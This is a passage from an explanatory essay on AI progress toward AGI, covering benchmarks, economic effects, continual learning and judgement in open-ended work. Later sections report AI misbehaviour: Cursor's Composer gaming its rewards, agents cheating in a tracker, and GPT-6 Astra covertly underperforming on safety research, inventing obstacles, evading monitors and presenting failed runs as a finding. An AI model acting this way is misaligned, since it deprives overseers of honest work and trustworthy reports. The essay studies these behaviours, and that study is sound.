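The test also gets harder as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average score could therefore stay at 65% even as AI takes over more of the work.

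### Why doing the tasks isn't doing the job

According to Brand and Burnham, even a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't mean that AI could replace the people in those occupations. An agent in a benchmark gets one set of instructions and hands in one product, while an employee also asks what the client wants, learns partway through that the budget has changed, and knows which company policy matters. Brand and Burnham expect AI that does well on these tests to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

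How much time this saves depends heavily on the failure rate. Say a task takes a person seven hours, checking the AI's version takes one hour, and the person starts from scratch whenever that version is unusable. If three-quarters of the AI's versions are usable, the task takes an average of 1 + 0.25 × 7, or 2.75 hours, about 60% less than without the AI. If only one in six is usable, the average is 6.8 hours, and the AI saves almost no time. A moderate improvement in the model can therefore take it from nearly worthless to very useful.

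The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every mistake, and that may be getting harder. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. The Decoder reports that stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person would find only by combining several sources. Fable 5 led the benchmark in June 2026 but fully solved 3% of the tasks. It looked better on Artificial Analysis's (2026) overall rating, which combines the share of requirements met with ratings of the analysis and presentation.

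Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, which is a lower bar than the charter's. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this bar, though it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also notes that his definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

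### What has happened in firms

AI's effects on real work should appear first in programming, since models are so good at it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm didn't later undo a larger share of them. That is a large gain, though developers can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

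Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of this size. If writing code is a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of:

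1 / (1 − f + f/s)

A 180% increase in code output makes s, the speedup in coding, equal to 2.8. If writing code is 36% of the work, releases rise by a factor of 1.3, or 30%. Even with infinitely fast coding, the factor would be only about 1.56, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and deal with users. The real figures may have another explanation, such as some of the extra code being of little use. But AI could be far better than people at a third of a job and still not speed up the rest.

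Gains from AI are less visible across the wider economy. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Flat margins are weak evidence that AI has not helped, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. Revenue per worker is a better sign of productivity, but an average over hundreds of firms could easily hide large gains at a few of them.

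The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and both organisations name AI as a possible cause.

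AI's abilities at the time can hardly explain the whole shortfall. In April 2023 the best model was GPT-4, whose time horizon was only a few minutes. Firms may have cut back on hiring because they expected better AI, because they had hired too many people during the pandemic, or because borrowing had become expensive. We can't tell these explanations apart just from a shortfall against an old trend.

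### Whether institutions or abilities set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. On their view, a firm that buys a better model still has to redesign its procedures, and a regulator still has to decide who is responsible when the model makes a mistake. They nonetheless call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research.

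OpenAI's *AI for human agency* also says that use lags behind ability, a gap it calls a "capability overhang". It reports that typical power users use seven times as much of the models' "thinking power" as typical users. This shows that the amount people use AI varies widely, but not that everyone else would gain by using more. OpenAI, which sells that computing power, expects AI to bring double-digit GDP growth.

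AI's economic effects may have been modest so far mostly because it lacks ability, rather than because diffusion is slow, as Hong and colleagues suggest. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest, so an employer gains little until AI can do a task well enough to take it over. If so, the effects could stay modest for a long time and then grow suddenly. A sufficiently capable AI might also need less reorganisation than earlier technologies did, because it could read the same emails and use the same software as the person it replaced. If old firms were slow to adopt it, new ones could start without the old procedures.

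If institutions limit how fast AI is adopted, years may pass between AI becoming good enough at a task and employers using it. If the limit is AI's ability, employers should use it almost as soon as it is good enough, as Epoch did with its charts. But Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, so it is close to the best case for fast adoption, whereas a hospital also has to satisfy insurers and licensing boards. The pace will probably differ a great deal between fields. Institutions seem least likely to slow adoption in AI research, which a few companies can reorganise as they like.

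For the same reason, economic effects are an unreliable sign of AGI. A system could meet the charter's definition in a laboratory years before its effects appeared in national statistics. A system could also transform an economy without being general, as tractors and combine harvesters did when they took over most farm work in rich countries.

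## Learning on the job and remembering it

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued that large firms were doing so little with AI because language models don't get better at a job by doing it, not because the firms' managers were slow (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had probably spent more than 100 hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at such tasks and still hired people, because people improved as they worked.

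His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and what works for its audience. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn that well in any office job by 2032. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training ends.

### Where six months of experience would go

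When a human editor learns that her employer hates slow openings, she remembers it. If the employer tells a language model the same thing, the correction goes into its context window. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on the text in that window, so its work can improve at once. Patel saw this when he wrote essays with a model. Its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and told it they were bad, its suggestions became good.

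The lesson isn't stored in the model's weights, though, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. The next session starts without it unless the harness saved some text to put back into the context. Todd put the limit in 2026 at about a week of experience, roughly what a context window could hold.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each pupil only one attempt. The teacher sends the pupil away and writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil tries to play from those instructions, but no instructions would be good enough. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the pupils are beginners. A model already has many of the skills for the job and may only need the particulars. In the same way, written notes would be much more useful to a professional saxophonist joining a new band. Much of the dispute is about how much of those six months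 is spent learning skills and how much learning particulars.

### Keeping experience as text

The simplest substitute for learning is to keep everything in the context window. By early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Two million tokens is about 25 novels. Suppose an editor's messages, drafts and comments come to 30,000 tokens a day. Over about six months, or 125 working days, they would total 3.75 million tokens, nearly twice the larger window, even without the video. Long contexts also take a lot of computation. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

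Compaction makes room, but the summary has to be written without knowing what will matter later. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Compaction can work very well over short jobs, and it was one of the two settings behind GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's games. But *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from Berkeley, found that compressing the context made models more efficient without making them much better at learning new tasks.

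An agent can also write notes in a file and read them in later sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats such notes as functionally the same as compaction, and expects them to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. In its example of notes going wrong, Kimi K2.5, which its developer has since replaced, treated any note at the start of its context as important and kept bringing up a note about apples when it was irrelevant. Claude ignored the same note.

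*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents whose weights were fixed but which could use stored lessons from earlier feedback. In one run of 23 tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without the lessons and 22 with them. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 13 successes to 19. Stored lessons can therefore help a lot, but even with the lessons, both models failed in more than three-quarters of their attempts.

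After enough months, the notes won't fit in the window either. Retrieval deals with this by searching the stored files and inserting only the passages that look relevant. Typically, software turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the current request. This works well for a fact such as the channel's usual video length, but less well for a lesson whose wording has nothing in common with the current task. A note about viewers leaving during a long explanation of tax law might be just what an editor needs for a video about submarines, but a search for "submarines" probably won't find it.

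### Why it is hard to train a model on its own work

Instead of storing text, a developer could train the model on what happened at work. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. New training damages old skills because the same weights serve many purposes. A model with only two weights is enough to show how. Its output is:

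output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the model has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. It is then trained only on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Since the second input is zero, w₂ has no effect on the error and stays at 1, while w₁ rises to 3. The model gets the new fact right, but (1, 1) now gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right output for both inputs. Training didn't find them because the error on the new fact doesn't depend on the old one.

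If the developer trains on both facts together, a remedy called rehearsal, the weights do go to 3 and −1. Rehearsal takes a lot of computation when the old material is most of the internet, so developers rehearse a sample of it or have the model generate practice examples. *CLaaS* (2026), a system that learns online from feedback in deployment, rehearses experiences it has saved from earlier jobs. The paper also cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger.

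Another remedy, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition might be the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. These contain 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many as the 16.8 million original weights. LoRA reduces forgetting, and removing the addition restores the original model. But Transformer reports that LoRA can't handle large changes of skill, and compares it to sticking notes in a cookbook, which won't easily turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

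Forgetting would be less of a problem if each lesson took only a little training. People often learn from a single remark, and researchers would call an AI that learned as much from each experience highly sample efficient. In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, much like reinforcement learning. He thinks current AI is worse than people at judging its own work reliably and at learning from each attempt, but he sees both as differences of degree.

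The reward is part of the difficulty. An employer who says "put the joke before the title" has told the editor what to change. If training reduces that comment to a pass or fail, the model has to find the change by trial and error, which takes more attempts than a busy employer will grade.

How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) talked to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, a platform for training models. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the discussion, O'Neill said that catastrophic forgetting sets in after hundreds of small updates if the model learns by imitating example answers or another model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves old skills better but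 also adds little new knowledge. Millidge added that a base model eventually stops improving under further training, which is why companies keep training new ones.

A model that changes also needs to be retested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is that it loses its certification, not that the update takes computing time. Benchmark reports, integration tests, outside approvals and red-team reviews (in which people try to make the model misbehave) all apply to one set of weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Malicious users could also teach it something harmful.

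*In-Cell Learning* proposes confining the updates to a range that keeps the released file unchanged, and proves that training can't move them outside it. This might satisfy a rule against changing the file, but the model's behaviour, which safety tests are meant to check, will still change as it learns.

### What the experiments have achieved

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested about the simplest case of learning on the job. Models from the Qwen3 family learned 20 facts in sequence, each stored in weights that the previous facts had already changed. The models could recite a new fact more easily than they could use it. Training on varied examples of a fact helped them answer unseen questions more than strict repetition did. Some of the forgetting was incomplete, since a model that no longer gave the right answer sometimes still assigned it a raised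 probability.

Twenty facts is very little compared with what an employee learns in six months on the job, and the gap between reciting the facts and using them is discouraging. An employee who could recite the refund policy but couldn't apply it to a customer's request would be little help.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* looked at more realistic changes: new subjects arriving over time, facts going out of date, and experience building up over many episodes. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, though noisy rewards disrupted it. This is hard to reconcile with O'Neill's remark that reinforcement learning adds little knowledge. Perhaps correcting an outdated answer takes a much smaller change to the weights than learning a new subject. The study concludes that continual learning is more than one capability, and that some changes require new weights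 while others need only outside tools.

Google has tried changing the design of the model itself. Its Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. In November 2025 Google followed with Nested Learning, in which some layers of the network change quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't overwrite everything else. Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard models on several benchmarks.

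HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. Google's tests showed that HOPE forgot less, but not that it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote the textbook on continual learning, said the method probably makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning paper, also doubted that the method was enough.

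Continual learning is more advanced in narrow systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance. Over five years, 25 new product configurations arrived, and the factories produced too much sensor data to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning cut the cost indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. But a model like this has a single job that the company can measure, whereas Patel's editor has to work out what a good result is.

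### Retraining on what users do

Most language models do learn from experience in one slow way, when the developer trains a new version. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts these central updates weeks to months apart. The coding tool Cursor has cut the interval to hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it retrains its Composer model:

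1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn what the users did, such as keeping an edit or complaining about it, into rewards.
3. Adjust all the weights by reinforcement learning.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests, and release it only if it hasn't become significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial comparing versions on real users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and cut users' dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

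Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor was discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make broken requests when it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it started asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards. A person who picked up such habits at work would probably know that their employer didn't want them.

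Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, and released a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, since users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to ignore.

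This is learning from deployment, but it isn't what Patel asked for, because everyone's feedback goes into one shared model and one customer's habits have very little effect among billions of tokens. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would come closer. But their rewards are noisy, so the model needs large batches of data to improve, and a single office produces much less.

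### Whether context and retraining will do

Patel still sees the same gap but now expects it to close sooner. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecasts superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI will soon automate AI research, where computers can check many of the results, and that this will produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. A co-author of AI 2027, a forecast of very fast AI progress, made much the same argument in a 2025 reply to him and gave even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028.

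Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also considers the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck. In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In a later interview, which FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) dates to July 2026, he said that his company had research worth scaling up. The company had released nothing by 25 November, so outsiders can't judge whether that research helps.

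Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argues that the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. He says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm that he and Javed have developed.

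On the other side, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. With a few weeks of the year left, Cursor's shared model is well short of that, and Patel still can't get AI to edit his videos. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling present systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expect the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would consider the problem solved.

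Hourly retraining would keep a model up to date, but training on millions of people's work still wouldn't capture what one employer wants. Notes and long contexts could supply some of that information. The two methods look much more promising together than alone, but they would still miss any skill that is specific to one workplace and too subtle to write down. Patel believes such skills make up a large part of most office jobs.

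His own experience partly weakens his argument. The model learned to write in his style from text, once it could read his rewritten paragraphs. Examples can convey a preference that nobody has put into words, so a harness that kept the best examples might preserve much more than one that kept only a summary. The harness would still have to choose the right examples from months of work.

Greenblatt doubts that poor learning is what holds AI back in most jobs. In 2025 he wrote that coding agents mostly failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own, and that better learning could wait. Evidence from software since then supports him, because time horizons have kept growing quickly even though models' weights stayed fixed during each task. But METR measures time horizons on tasks that a skilled newcomer can do, so its results are poor evidence about work that depends on months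 of familiarity.

If AI learned like a person, the effects could be very large, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. Patel imagines one system learning every job in the economy at once. Greenblatt puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as much. With that much computation, an AI that learned as much per operation as a person does would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He infers that early versions will either learn less than a person from each experience or need more computation to learn as much.

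### Comparing an AI with a new hire

A test based on Patel's example could settle the dispute. A firm would give an AI system and a new employee the same job for six months, with the same files, manager and feedback. Judges would mark their work every month without knowing which was which. The AI could use any mixture of context, notes, retrieval and retraining, since the dispute is about whether those are enough.

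What matters is how much each of them improves. The AI might start far ahead and learn almost nothing, so the firm should also run a copy of the system whose memory it wipes every night. The marks below are invented:

| | First week | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| New employee | 40 | 80 |
| AI with its memory | 65 | 72 |
| Same AI, wiped every night | 65 | 65 |

In this example, six months of experience raises the employee's score by 40 marks and the AI's by 7. If the AI gained about as much as the employee in job after job, it would be hard to argue that it lacked anything essential. If it improved for a few weeks and then stopped, while the employee kept improving, Patel would be right about the substitutes the firm had tried. Because a system that starts at 65 has less room to improve, the firm should also count how often the manager has to repeat a correction.

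Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work don't answer this, because they compare successive models rather than the same model six months apart. Developers now release new models so often that the one being tested would be outdated before the test ended. The firm could therefore run two copies, keeping one on the original model and moving the other, with all its notes, to each new release. If only the second copy improved, the improvement would come mainly from the developer's training, not from what the AI had learned on the job.

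## Judgement and dependability in open-ended work

Current systems are much better at tasks whose results software can check than at open-ended tasks, where people have to judge the results and often disagree. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the result. Software can't check an editor's choice between two cuts, for example, and even an editor who remembered every correction would still have to judge which cut is better.

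### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of graded attempts. In mathematics, a developer can get them from a proof checker, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a formally written proof. The model makes thousands of attempts and Lean identifies the valid ones, so no mathematician has to check them. A test suite can grade software in much the same way, although a model can sometimes pass the tests without writing a correct program.

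When someone chooses a research direction for a team, the results take months and also depend on luck and on how well the team does the work, so a direction that failed may still have been a sensible choice. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, uses this example to explain why reinforcement learning has done more for coding and mathematics than for other work.

A developer could instead ask experts to judge the plans straight away, but their judgements would be noisy. If an expert picks the better of two plans 60% of the time, her right judgements outnumber her wrong ones by 20 in every hundred, compared with 100 for a perfect judge. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgements, so the developer would need about 25 times as many of hers to get an equally clear signal. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share,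 so if they all prefer plans that sound confident, training will teach the model to sound confident.

Using another model as the judge would be much cheaper. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tried this in *The Counterexample Game*, using a standard exercise in philosophy. One copy of a model looks for a counterexample to a definition, such as the Pope for "a bachelor is an unmarried man". Another copy repairs the definition, and the process repeats. Across 20 concepts and thousands of rounds, human experts and a model judge both rejected many of the counterexamples, but the model accepted about twice as many as the experts. The definitions grew longer without becoming more accurate.

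A model trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to produce bad counterexamples along with good ones. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects was also too generous.

### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 shows

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers.

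These results are better evidence of reasoning than any benchmark score, because there were no answers to memorise. Memorisation had been a real worry a year earlier. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, and the mathematician who kept the list replied that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports this and adds that when OpenAI announced ten more solutions in August 2026, it published formal proofs that a computer could check.

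About 45% of the October papers came with such proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a proof checker would catch.

The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems, which hardly matters because a failed proof wastes little more than computing time. But if a company asked for 4,000 business plans and 372 were good, someone would have to read them all and might well pick the wrong ones.

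The problems were also set in advance. Mathematicians had already decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving and had stated it exactly. Mathematical research also includes asking good new questions and noticing that a definition is the wrong one, and Lean can't assess either of these.

### METR's two judgement tasks

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks meant to test the kind of judgement that AI research requires. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

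The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably a standard of competence, so a design could meet it and still not be one METR would want to use. METR's staff are also a demanding comparison, because they design evaluations for a living. Most adults would also fail to produce a useful one. The result is evidence that models fall short of experts at this task, but it is little evidence of how they compare with people in general.

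Earlier tests show more clearly what goes wrong. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

In METR's other judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the same dataset as in its September test of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). To build that dataset, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected short arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics, along with 951 critiques of them, about half written by models. Six people gave a total of 1,458 ratings, scoring each critique from 0 to 1 overall and on several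 more specific questions, including how central its target is to the argument and how successfully it attacks that target.

The idea is that people who will never agree about free will can still agree that a particular objection misses the point. One argument in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
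3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique of an argument objects that the first premise, which reports a woman's moral belief, already contains an "ought". The objection is wrong because reporting a moral belief doesn't endorse it, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique places the moral claim in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, because this implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength, after reasoning that included no challenge to the objection.

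Cooper and colleagues score a model on every pair of critiques of the same argument. If the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, its penalty is the difference between the two human ratings. The model's error is the total penalty divided by the number of pairs. Suppose people rate three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A model that swaps the first two gets a penalty of 0.4 on one of the three pairs, for an error of 0.13. A model that reverses the whole order gets penalties of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, for an error of 0.53.

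The main weakness of this test is that its only answer key is the raters' judgement. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and a model that detected something she had missed would lose marks for it. She rechecked her biggest disagreements with the best models, and raters who disagreed strongly discussed the reasons, but some subjectivity remains. A model could also score well just by recognising the style, because models wrote many of the weak critiques, while the long ones by the researchers are almost always strong.

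More capable models generally did better on the dataset. Letting a model "think" before it answered typically didn't help, though it had greatly improved results in mathematics. The experiments used models from 2025, so newer ones may gain more from thinking.

Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that peer-reviewed journals have published philosophy articles written by AI. Some journals have received large numbers of AI-generated submissions, so the success rate could be very low despite a few acceptances. AI has also written some of the referees' reports, which makes acceptance weaker evidence of quality than it used to be.

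### Shops run by AI

Running a shop takes many small judgements, and the money it makes is a rough measure of how good they are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, recounts that Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, began with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and within a year had AI agents running shops and cafés.

Its shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. The founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed the applicants and hired staff. It also got the staff schedules wrong and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. SFist reported that Luna was paying female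 employees less and repeatedly ordering candles (*AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles*, 2026).

By September, Huxiu was reporting that an AI-run shop in San Francisco had lost $62,000 in its first four months. The agent had fallen behind on the rent and approved time off without accounting for who would cover the shifts. Huxiu doesn't name the shop, but the city and dates fit Andon Market. At that rate, Luna's $100,000 would last a little over six months.

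The loss alone proves little, because new shops often lose money at first and Andon Labs didn't give a human manager the same lease and budget for comparison. SFist also suspects that publicity may be part of the purpose, in which case the company can tolerate losses that an ordinary shopkeeper couldn't.

The individual mistakes are more informative. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of Mona, the café's agent. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they told it that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

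A language model could surely explain, if asked, that a café without a stove can't fry eggs, but Mona apparently didn't use that knowledge when it placed the order. Exam questions rarely test whether a candidate will use relevant knowledge without being reminded of it, because the candidate can see from the question which knowledge is needed. Both businesses opened before GPT-6 Astra came out, so a newer agent might avoid these mistakes.

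### Failures of ability and failures of disposition

Good judgement is of limited use to an employer if the system shows it only some of the time. A system may be undependable because it lacks an ability, like a pianist who can't yet play a difficult passage reliably, or because of a disposition, like a pianist who can play it but doesn't try. One way to tell which is to keep the task the same and change only the incentives or the way the task is described. If the work improves, the system already had the ability to do it better.

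Variation between repeated runs is mostly a matter of ability. How much it matters depends on whether anyone can check the results. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99% of the time, but all five will succeed only 8% of the time. A mathematician with a proof checker gets the first figure, because one valid proof is enough. A shop that needs a sensible staff schedule every week gets the second. (Real runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which brings both figures closer to 60%.)

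False statements made with confidence are a mixture of the two. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Being calibrated takes ability, since the system has to know how likely it is to be wrong. But training can also teach a model to bluff. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points and honesty is worth zero. If a wrong answer costs three points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth:

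p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 75%, so a model trained under the second rule should learn to admit ignorance below that level.

The second rule still requires known correct answers. A developer can use it to teach calibration about capital cities, but it is harder to use it to teach calibration about whether a research plan is good, where misplaced confidence would do the most harm. In Epoch's work test, for instance, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a finding.

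Models have made some progress in recognising uncertainty. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a website for someone who was changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. This shows that Astra can ask a good question, but OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Astra does so.

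Cheating is mainly a matter of disposition, though it takes some skill to do well. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

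Google made both the third model and the last, so rates can differ eightfold within one company. In June, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more than any other public model, yet OpenAI now has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table. The two tests differ, but the contrast suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating without making a model less capable.

Even if an agent cheated on only 0.8% of ordinary tasks, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks. The rate on ordinary work could well be lower, because scenarios that test for cheating usually offer some temptation. It could also be higher than anyone has measured, if a capable model cheats in ways that testers don't notice.

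OpenAI found the clearest failure of disposition in its own model, GPT-6 Astra, and described it in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when helping with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities research. It could evidently have done better on the safety tasks, and it didn't disclose that it was holding back.

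The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse those openly. The secrecy is the more serious problem. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning for reasons OpenAI hasn't identified. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap despite its cheating in METR's tests, so a model can be untrustworthy in one way and not in another.

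The distinction matters for AGI because most definitions measure ability. Under DeepMind's levels, a model that cheats could still rank as Expert. But under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be "highly autonomous", and people can't leave a system to work alone if they have to check its results for sabotage. Poor calibration counts against a system under either definition, because knowing the limits of one's knowledge is one of the mental abilities DeepMind wants to test.

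Covert underperformance also makes tests less reliable. Testers have usually assumed that a model does its best and that a low score therefore means low ability. If models sometimes hold back, a low score is weaker evidence against AGI, and testers will have to look for signs of withheld effort as well as cheating.

### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

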